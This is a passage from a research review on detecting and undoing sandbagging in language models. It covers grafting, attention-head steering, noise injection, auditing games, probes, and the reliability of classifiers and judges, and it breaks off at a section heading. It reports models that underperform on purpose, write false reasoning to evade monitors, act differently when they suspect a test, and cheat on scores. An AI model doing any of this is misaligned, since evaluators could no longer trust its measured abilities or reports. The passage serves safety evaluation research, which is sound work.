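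Tan and colleagues did recover the full capability of the circuit-broken models with a second method, *context grafting*. They stored what the model's attention mechanism computes from the password and inserted it at every layer when the password was absent. They prove that this has the same effect as typing the password, so it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know how to unlock the model. The recovery does confirm that circuit-breaking left the capability in place. A wrong password in the same format worked as well as the right one.

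### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues studied sandbagging through a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They gave 400 MMLU questions to four models with about 20 to 70 billion parameters, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt that encouraged wrong answers. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together across the questions, and kept the strongest quarter of the connections. They also sorted the heads into groups that work closely together when the model answers honestly.

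When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer connections within their own groups in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points. The researchers also asked two of the models for random answers or refusals, and those requests had much less effect than sandbagging.

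Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. The table shows the MMLU accuracy of two models prompted to underperform.

| Model | Sandbagging | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 27% | 65% |

The study compared the selected heads with three kinds of control: heads chosen at random, random heads from the same layers, and random heads with similar numbers of connections. The selected heads recovered more than the average of each control in all 16 combinations. Steering them lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. The size of the gain is less certain. In a separate test on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, Mistral-24B gained only 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the connections.

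Another version of the method uses correct answers to train a small correction to the selected heads. With four examples, it raised Mistral-24B to 71%, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its results varied much less between runs. On two password-locked Mistral models it scored about 52%, far above full fine-tuning at 28% and 18%. But writing the first few words of the model's answer for it, an ordinary prompting technique, worked about as well, scoring 57% and 50%. These two models are therefore a weak test of whether interventions inside a model can find capabilities that prompting misses. Prompting was less effective on one circuit-broken model, where the trained correction scored 39%, compared with 28% for the best ordinary prompt and 34% for the best fine-tuning method.

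### Adding noise to the weights

An older method requires no honest recording. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a model's weights and measure how its score changes. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if it disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying skill, the score rises, which suggests that the model was withholding a capability. In one experiment, Mistral Large sandbagged on a set of mathematics problems without being explicitly told to, and noise restored its full performance.

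Later results have been mixed. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted models to sandbag, noise raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 56% but slightly lowered GPT-OSS-20B's. Their circuit-broken models scored close to zero under noise. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered no more than 3% of the gap on any of their eleven password-locked models. Noise may therefore disrupt an instruction in the prompt more easily than behaviour trained into the weights.

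In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of the same models after the researchers had unlocked them, often by nearly as much. A higher score under noise is still useful to an evaluator because it shows that the first score was too low, though the cause may have been poor elicitation rather than sandbagging. The method also requires many runs with different amounts of noise, which takes a lot of compute when each run is a long task.

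### Finding an honest reference

Grafting and the attention-head method both compare an honest state with a sandbagging one. In the experiments, the researchers can produce the honest state because they know the password or wrote the instruction to sandbag. An evaluator who knew the password could reveal the capability by typing it, and would hardly need grafting.

Le and colleagues reply that their method needs very few honest answers. Grafting recovered 97% of the gap with two examples each of honest and sandbagged answers, and all of it with five. The examples can also come from a harmless task. A direction found on grade-school science questions recovered hidden answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Across four question sets and four model sizes, directions from a different question set recovered 91% to 98% on average, about as much as directions from the same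 set. An evaluator who got honest answers to a few harmless questions could then use them to test for a dangerous capability.

This argument has a gap, because the models in the transfer experiments withheld their ability on both sets of questions. A model that sandbags only on dangerous tasks would answer the science questions honestly, leaving no sandbagged answers to compare. Greenblatt and colleagues had a similar problem with fine-tuning, where training on a subject they had never locked recovered little of the locked performance in other subjects. Directions also transferred less well between models that Le and colleagues had locked separately, recovering between 48% and 76%.

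The method's clearest limit is that a direction found for one kind of sandbagging doesn't work on another. Le and colleagues found that the direction for prompted sandbagging was nearly at right angles to the one for a fine-tuned lock, and using the prompted direction to undo the lock recovered about 0% of the gap. An evaluator therefore can't tell a model to sandbag, record the resulting direction, and use it to undo sandbagging that has some other cause. When the researchers looked for a direction on the science questions without using the password, it recovered only about 28% of the gap on WMDP, compared with about 90% when they had a handful of unlocked answers.

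Two later studies relied on less. To choose heads in password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the opening of the model's answer and used its behaviour from there in place of the honest state. This works only if some prompting technique already recovers part of the capability.

In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) use correct answers in place of the honest state. They calculate a single vector that makes the model favour the right answers to a set of labelled questions when it is added to the activations at one layer. The best version ignores small effects that are probably specific to those questions. With 40 labelled questions, it raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so only the improvement beyond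 that required knowledge.

The vector was nearly at right angles to the honest direction, yet it unlocked two models on which the honest direction had failed, so several different directions may unlock the same model. The vector probably did not teach the models the answers, because it has only a few thousand numbers and Tan and colleagues tested it on new questions. But their method, like fine-tuning, requires an answer key, so it can't help with a task that nobody can mark. They also tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

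Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works on a model that came to sandbag on its own. Le and colleagues say that grafting would then require a few honest examples from a model that sandbags in the same way and a sandbagging signal simple enough to lie along a small number of directions, but neither condition is certain to hold.

### When a model suspects a test

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to recognize that it may be in a test, and some recent models mention this possibility in their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did in an automated audit. Anthropic attributes the increase more to extra refusals and a change in their phrasing than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. Such comments don't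 show that a model acts on its suspicion, so testers need to compare how it behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Steering lets them create this comparison artificially by changing the activations that represent being tested.

In 2025, Hua and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between a model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing real use. They used it to get a model that recognised evaluations to behave as if it were in real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) describes steering against evaluation awareness as increasingly common in safety evaluations, and cites Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

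There is little evidence that this kind of steering can reveal a hidden *capability*. The closest positive result comes from models that Le and colleagues trained to sandbag whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. Grafting recovered nearly all of the models' hidden performance, even when the announcement was worded in a way they had not seen in training. But the researchers knew exactly what triggered the sandbagging and could remove that trigger to record an honest state.

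*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with Llama-3.3-70B. The model answered 58.6% of a sample of WMDP questions correctly, but only 15.6% when prompted to underperform. Steering along a direction that distinguished tests from real use recovered less than 5% of the gap. Steering with the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many parts with human-readable labels, recovered 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to indicate real use recovered 83%.

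Even the 25% recovery may not reflect much restored ability, because guessing at random among four options would recover about 22% of the gap. Steering with a feature unrelated to tests, one for Japanese emoticons and cute expressions, recovered 21.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that steering with these features may only have added noise. They suggest that the direction for evaluation awareness failed because the model was following an instruction to sandbag, which it could do without recognising a test. This fits Le and colleagues' later finding that steering has to act on the mechanism that causes the sandbagging.

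It is also hard to be sure that steering changes only evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors suppressed awareness as effectively as vectors made for that purpose. If almost any steering vector has the same effect, a fall in stated awareness is weak evidence that the model's view of its situation has changed.

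Evaluation awareness also takes different forms, which are associated with different refusal rates. Zhuang and Aranguri gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention a test, and sampled 500 responses to each. The model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Among responses that mentioned a test, steering toward awareness lowered the share concerned only with safety from 44% to 19% and raised the share concerned only with ability from 29% to 57%. Testers therefore can't use a single measure of how far steering has raised or suppressed awareness to predict how the model's refusals will change. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted such thoughts into the model's reasoning to find out whether they cause the difference in refusals, but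 their paper describes the direction of the effect inconsistently, so the correlation is the more reliable result.

Strong steering can also damage the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering made models mention a test more often, by an amount that varied between models, but some strong settings made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. In a capability evaluation, an evaluator could easily mistake this damage for a lack of ability.

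At present, prompting often works better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose outputs contain a particular marker more often when the prompt looks like a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, while steering vectors had less effect. Telling it that it was in deployment also had much less effect, perhaps because developers can evaluate deployed models too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared many steering methods on two models and found that none balanced the intended effect against side effects better than prompting did.

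Prompts may become less effective as models improve. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a more capable model could recognise a reassuring sentence as part of the test and ignore it, or become more suspicious. Steering does not depend on the model believing what a tester writes, so it could still be useful when such prompts fail, if testers can find the right direction.

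## Can evaluators tell a model that holds back from one that is weak?

If a model's score rises after an intervention, the first score was too low. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have been trying and the intervention helped it. Evaluators don't have to decide between these explanations if they only want to know what the model can do, but they do if they want to know whether it was holding back. They can then make the mistake of missing a sandbagger or flagging an honest model.

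Many recovery experiments can't measure the second kind of error, mistaking a weak model for one that is holding back, because they test only models that sandbag. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, assumes that evaluators already suspect the model and covers only how to recover its hidden knowledge.

### The auditing game

Researchers from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic directly tested whether sandbagging can be detected in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

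The blue team did not know how the red team had made the models. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest, but not with the others. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every honest model, and present understandable evidence. The red team could give any model odd habits that didn't affect its scores, to try to cause false alarms.

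| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on many tasks unless given a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger only on hacking challenges; overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with the same odd habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
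| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked nine times as large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of the five models at first and two with training access. Calling every model honest would have got three right. The early success with Oak was partly luck, because the team most suspected Oak of sandbagging on reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't. The rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, since a win required 90% confidence.

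### Transcripts and prompts

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It started with the transcripts, where models that weren't holding back often looked as if they were. An AI agent that searched the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, which seemed strange for such a large model. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the kind a weaker model really makes, and the team reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

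Transcripts had been more useful in an easier practice game, where the honest models had no odd habits. One sandbagger had been trained on the answers of a model told to make mistakes, and some of its errors were clearly deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the question asked for two. The team caught it and flagged no honest models, but rated the other sandbagger only 49% likely to be sandbagging.

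The blue team also tried 16 prompts, including some that should not help an honest model, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Honest models sometimes improved anyway, and Cedar improved less than Yew did. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% when the prompt included a winning game. The opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves, but the team took the improvement as strong evidence of sandbagging.

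Trying many prompts also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of raising an honest model's score by a suspicious amount. If their effects are independent, at least one of the 16 will do so about 56% of the time.

### What the probes picked up

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The blue team trained probes to detect deception, using true and false statements paired with an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. The probes were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

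The team had some reason to doubt the probes. Double negatives triggered them on Baobab and Oak, and the team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. The team rightly discarded one probe on Oak because nobody could interpret its scores, which did not rise even when the team told Oak to underperform. The red team caused these problems without training any model directly against the probes, which the rules forbade.

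The team misjudged Maple because its scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. After the game, the researchers used a larger and more varied set, and the difference disappeared. Baselines are hard to choose in general. A model's test scores will look normal if it is also deceptive on the baseline, and if the baseline is very different from the test, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with deception.

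### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct transcript from the relevant task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's accuracy rose from 37% to 54% on the science questions and from 75% to 92% on the reasoning puzzles. Both results were above what the password produced, one slightly and the other well above, and the team was convinced that Cedar was sandbagging.

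Training also raised honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on the reasoning puzzles. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking challenges. It trained Oak on reasoning and programming, but Oak's hacking score did not improve, and the team wrongly concluded that Oak was probably honest. Training on one task had removed Cedar's sandbagging on others, but Oak was not sandbagging on the tasks the team used. Training models not to refuse harmful requests did not raise any scores.

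### What the researchers found after the game

After the game, the researchers tried more methods, knowing which models were sandbagging. One hacking demonstration raised Oak's score from 28% to 64%, which would probably have exposed it as sandbagging. But the password raises Oak's score to only 41%, so the gain from the demonstration would have overstated how much the model was withholding.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* presents noise as a way to detect sandbagging, but the effect of noise was too inconsistent to classify a single model. A model's best score under noise averaged 1.09 times its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it wasn't. Probes trained on deliberate underperformance flagged Cedar on some tasks but missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and refusals in both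 sandbaggers. But the red team had made both from an honest model whose most active feature also related to refusals, even though that model had refused nothing.

These results suggest what might have worked, but they are weaker evidence than the blinded results. A team that did not know the answers would also have had to choose the right method and know how to interpret its output.

### Did the models know they were sandbagging?

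Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, acknowledge in a commentary that password-locking is "not structurally different" from ordinary under-elicitation. In both cases, some change to the input makes the model do better. Cedar may have learned to imitate a weaker model without representing this as underperformance, which would leave little for a detector to find. The researchers could have fully elicited the honest models before the game, but evaluators can't count on that with real models. The researchers could instead have required the sandbaggers to have some concept of themselves as underperforming.

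A model that sandbagged on its own might be easier to catch, because it would probably have to reason about when and how to do so. Monitoring its written reasoning would not always work, though. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models evaded such monitoring 16% to 36% of the time by writing false reasoning.

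*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later tested lie detectors on 13 model organisms that were trained to deny a hidden behaviour and whose written reasoning showed that they knew about it. One type underperformed on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 81% to 85% when a prompt made models lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained organisms. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

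Cooney and colleagues also re-examined the study whose probe method the blue team had followed. That study had reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected an error in how the threshold was set, the 96% figure fell to 73.2%.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with larger probes and about 163,000 training transcripts. They measured AUC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. It was between 90% and 99.7% for five of eight organisms that denied a hidden goal, but only 63% for the mathematics sandbagger. The sandbagger's AUC rose to 93% when the context included an example of the sandbagging, and they argue that without one the model may not have believed it had the goal. An evaluator who already had such an example would need a probe much less.

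Another of their organisms secretly promoted a company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, with a 2% false-positive rate in both cases. Questioning a model when it has no reason to sandbag could therefore reveal very little. These probes also test whether a model lies about its behaviour, not whether it underperforms.

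### Comparing a model with chance, or with itself

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to assess people suspected of faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Guessing on 100 four-option questions would produce 10 or fewer correct answers less than once in a thousand tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, but they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The test would not have caught Cedar either, since it scored 37% on four-option science questions, above the 25% expected from guessing.

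*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for one sandbagging Gemma 2 model, an activation-based method separated multiple-choice questions from a benign baseline by more than 11 standard deviations. The method also detects backdoors and political censorship, so a flag shows only that a model behaves unusually on some inputs. Evaluators would still have to establish that the model was underperforming.

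*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging without needing to know the model's full ability. It gives the model a harmless data-analysis test but describes it as a stand-in for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and trains the model on invented documents that support this description. If the model does worse once it believes the description, it tends to sandbag. The result doesn't show whether the model sandbagged on any particular real evaluation.

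### When sandbagging is rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags. If a share *r* of models sandbag, and a test flags a share *t* of the sandbaggers and a share *f* of the honest models, the probability that a flagged model is sandbagging is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Except for the 40% in the first row, the numbers in the table are invented, including the 90% of sandbaggers that the test catches. The 40% comes from the auditing game, in which two of the five models were sandbagging.

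| Share of models sandbagging | False-positive rate | Sandbaggers flagged per 1,000 models | Honest models flagged per 1,000 models | Probability that a flagged model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 1 | about 10 | 8% |

If 1% of models sandbag, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for a flag to justify the 90% confidence the game required. Nobody knows what share of real models sandbag, so an evaluator has to assume a share to turn a flag into a probability.

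The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of an honest agent's steps and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-step tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the evaluator responds. An 8% chance of sandbagging may justify some extra elicitation, but it would be a poor basis for announcing that a company's model had deceived its testers.

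### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The auditing researchers recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations before testing them for dangerous capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The training also corrects ordinary under-elicitation, so developers don't need to know which problem a model had.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes the usual limits of fine-tuning: open-ended tasks may lack good demonstrations, and outside testers often can't train the model. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can also disrupt how a reasoning model works. And a model might perform well whenever it recognises that it is being trained, then go back to sandbagging.

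*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* addresses the shortage of good demonstrations. The researchers trained models to sandbag on mathematics, science and programming, then tried to restore their performance using only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was much weaker, training the model to imitate its answers disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered the remaining performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the scoring instead. The combination worked only if the model could not tell training from deployment. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and single-step.

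Developers also can't tell from removal whether the model had been sandbagging. AISI considers this worth knowing because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

### What a guided method would have to show

A detector has to distinguish a model that holds back from an honest model with the same low score. Raising Cedar's score would not show that guided generation can do this, because guidance toward correct answers can improve the results of any model that sometimes succeeds.

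Some steering results look promising in this respect, because neither grafting nor the attention-head method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* changed honest performance much. But in both studies the honest comparison was the same model when it was not sandbagging, so it had much less room to improve. Baobab would be a harder test, because it was honest and still gained 10 points from one demonstration.

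A convincing blinded test would include honest models that are under-elicited or have odd habits, and sandbaggers made in several ways, some as selective as Oak. The testers would have no password or recording of honest behaviour, and would fix their method and the threshold for flagging a model before receiving the models. Their method would also need to outperform fine-tuning on one demonstration, the best detector in the auditing game, using the same amount of compute.

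The test would also need many more models. If a method cleared all three honest models in a game like this one, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate was below 1%, the method would have to clear about 300 honest models with no false positives, and 300 variants of one original model would be weaker evidence than 300 unrelated models.

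## How far do the results depend on the classifier?

Guidance can find only what its property classifier recognises, and it amplifies the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier puzzle, plausible wrong answers were 99 times as common as right ones, but guidance raised the right answer's share to about 91% because the classifier gave the wrong ones a score of only 0.001. If the classifier gives them 0.1 instead, the right answer's share falls to about 9%, even though the model is the same.

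Yes-or-no classifiers have the same problem. If one output in 1,000 is a real success and the classifier also accepts 1% of the failures, at most about 9% of the accepted outputs are real successes. Similarly, when sandbagging is rare, most of the models flagged by a sandbagging test are honest. Rarer capabilities therefore need more accurate classifiers, and rare capabilities are the main reason to use guidance.

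### Outputs that look expert and are wrong

This kind of error is likely on dangerous tasks. A laboratory protocol or a plan for a cyberattack can use the right vocabulary, follow a sensible order and still contain a mistake that makes it useless. A classifier that responds to signs of expertise would score it almost as highly as one that works.

The error rate can be very high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four open-weight models with harmful requests, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. People then rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these answers, or 78%, were harmless. (The text describes the 78% as harmful, but the counts fit its remark that the lowest ratings were the most common.) Angell and colleagues used the same judge to count requests that produced a harmful answer within 10,000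 samples, so false positives may account for some of their total. Their error rate may have been lower because they didn't use jailbreaks, which can distort a model's text.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This was a hard test, since every answer had already passed one judge, but guided generation creates similar conditions because it selects outputs for their high scores. The human raters assessed whether the model complied, not whether its advice would work, so even the answers they confirmed as harmful are weak evidence of capability. Malicious code that could never run might still count as harmful.

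Testers can often catch a false positive by checking the output. If a guided model writes a program that breaks into a test network, the finding stands even if the classifier was unreliable. A search that finds nothing leaves no output to check, so a negative result depends much more on the classifier.

### Forms of the property that nobody described

If a classifier gives some form of the property a score of zero, guidance never produces that form, no matter how often ordinary sampling would.

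Even superficial changes can create such blind spots. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 600 replies and compared the verdicts of eight judges. Most judges hardly changed their verdicts. But when a harmful reply began with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.5% when the researchers just repeated the test. The figure for Claude was 0.4%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), one judge missed 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers when they were rewritten as stories, although human ratings barely changed.

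Describing the missing form to the judge may not help. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly kept using their built-in idea of harm when told to use a different one. All three studies concern harmful content, where researchers know what the judge should have caught. Testing a judge on an unfamiliar method of attack would be harder, because nobody would have an example.

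The best way to depend less on the classifier is to define the property by an outcome that can be checked directly. For example, a simulated network can record whether an attacker reached the target, whatever route the attacker took. Where only a judge can score the output, testers can grade a random sample of the outputs it rejected, but this takes a lot of work, and a small sample will probably miss a rare success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures false alarms but not misses, on the grounds that grading rejected answers would cost too much.

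Testers may also discover a blind spot in the classifier after they finish sampling. If they used the weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, they can rescore the samples under a new definition of the property, but rescoring cannot recover a form of the property that never appeared in those samples.

### Optimising a flawed score

How much harm a flawed score does depends on how the method uses it. Best-of-*K* sampling would still work if the puzzle's wrong answer scored 0.1, because the right answer scores higher and is selected whenever it is among the *K* samples. The method fails when some wrong outputs score higher than any right one, and drawing more samples then makes the result worse.

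Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a system that draws *N* outputs, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward score. Their mathematics also applies if "unsafe" is replaced by "wrong". Suppose a share ε of all outputs are wrong, pass the filter and outscore every right answer. The probability that the system returns a wrong output is then

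1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε at 1%, this probability is about 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that failure can become almost certain as *N* grows, even when the average errors of both scores are arbitrarily small, because selection depends on the highest-scoring outputs rather than typical ones. A classifier that is highly accurate on ordinary outputs may therefore be unsuitable for a search.

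*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of a jailbreak that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each request. Evaluators usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. In one comparison, this jailbreak had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They also found that people did not consistently rate answers from later stages of an attack's optimisation as more harmful.

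Evaluators can limit the effect of classifier errors by selecting less aggressively. If 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong, at most 2% of the top-scoring half can be wrong, but the entire top-scoring 1% could be. Wachi and colleagues derive a general limit of this kind, but note that limiting selection cannot remove wrong outputs the filter has already accepted. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop before quality falls, and reports better results than standard best-of-*N*.

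Gentle selection also limits the increase in real successes, which is a serious drawback in a search for rare capabilities. If a success appears once in 1,000 outputs, picking from the top half can at most raise its frequency to 2 in 1,000.

Another response is to collect several accepted outputs for each task. If 22% of accepted outputs are real and the errors are independent, ten outputs have about a 92% chance of including at least one real one. But guided outputs often resemble one another, so all ten may contain the same mistake.

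### Success that shows only at the end

In a long task, the classifier needs to detect progress as well as success. Suppose a task has four stages and the model completes each one in a tenth of its attempts, so it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. If the classifier can detect each completed stage, the tester can save that state and continue from it, and will need about 40 attempts at single stages. A classifier that can score only the finished task provides no guidance along the way.

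Training a classifier to recognise progress requires information about individual steps. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of robots that ask for help, explains that labelling every step takes experts a lot of time and is often subjective, whereas recording whether the whole task succeeded is easier and more objective but doesn't show which step went wrong. *DC-W2S* (2026) uses the most useful parts of an imperfectly labelled dataset to train a step-by-step grader for biological reasoning. Such a grader could reduce the need for expert labels, but a convincing chain of reasoning may still lead to an experiment that fails.

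A grader based on human methods may also give low scores to a model that works differently. Weighted ensemble and sequential Monte Carlo protect against this only to a limited extent. Their estimates stay correct on average even with poor forecasts of progress, but such forecasts can make a single run almost useless.

The final score can also be unreliable, because a model may cheat, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. Guidance toward a high score would favour cheating as much as solving the task, so testers need to examine how the model got its score.

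### Capabilities that evaluators cannot grade

Evaluators can test a program by running it, even if nobody on the team understands how it works. They have no comparably safe way to test a new idea for a biological weapon, and a panel of experts may reject a correct idea because it is unfamiliar.

Researchers study this problem with weak supervision, in which a weaker model stands in for the human grader and a stronger one for a model beyond human skill. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, for example, reinforcement learning on a weak supervisor's scores usually failed unless the model had first learned to imitate the supervisor's answers.

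This result is more encouraging for training than for guidance. In training, imitation disrupted the sandbagging before the scores were needed, whereas guided generation has no imitation step and relies on the scores throughout.

A weak supervisor may be more useful as a critic than as a grader. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers without having to solve the problem or judge whether the answers are correct. The stronger model uses the comments to improve its answers and is then trained to do as well without them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak supervisors, and the strong model usually learned to give the best one the most weight without being told which one it was.

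Applying these methods to dangerous-capability evaluations raises a circularity problem. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that such training usually assumes the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and argues that researchers need to find out whether it does. Evaluators are trying to answer that same question. The experiments also use tasks with known answers, so the researchers can confirm that the method worked.

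Better statistics can't fully make up for a weak grader either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

### When steering changes the model too much

Activation steering can change a model in unintended ways, and even a perfect classifier scores only the steered model. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) developed a method that adjusts steering strength to the context. They steered four models toward one task at a time and tested them on eleven tasks. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B away from refusing, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 88% to 6%. An evaluator who used steering to overcome refusals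 could therefore conclude that a model lacked a skill that the steering had disrupted.

The damage varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell by only 4 percentage points. Ordinary steering at a fixed strength lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by only 2, though it was less effective at preventing refusals. Fine-tuning on the ten examples used to adjust the steering was much more harmful, lowering average accuracy across the eleven tasks by 31 to 67 points. The side effects of steering are therefore a reason to check a steered model's general abilities, but they don't always make fine-tuning the better choice.

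Steering can also create misbehaviour that the original model rarely shows. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, derived steering directions from copies of models that they had trained to write insecure code. Although the directions came from this one narrow task, they led six models to answer a wide range of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-32B gave coherent harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests without steering and 57.5% with it. The copy trained on insecure code did so for 21.7%. The steering result shows that the model could produce such answers, but 57.5% would be a misleading estimate of how often the original model does.

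Very strong steering produced the opposite error. In one experiment, harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.3% at the weakest setting to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the strongest. Only 4 of the 313 answers at the strongest setting were coherent enough to count, so the zero does not show that the model had become safe.

Steering can also change how often a model refuses, even when refusal is not the target. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering affected how often jailbreaks succeeded and made models refuse harmless requests more often. A change in a capability score may therefore partly reflect a change in how often the model refuses.

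### Telling a finding from an artefact

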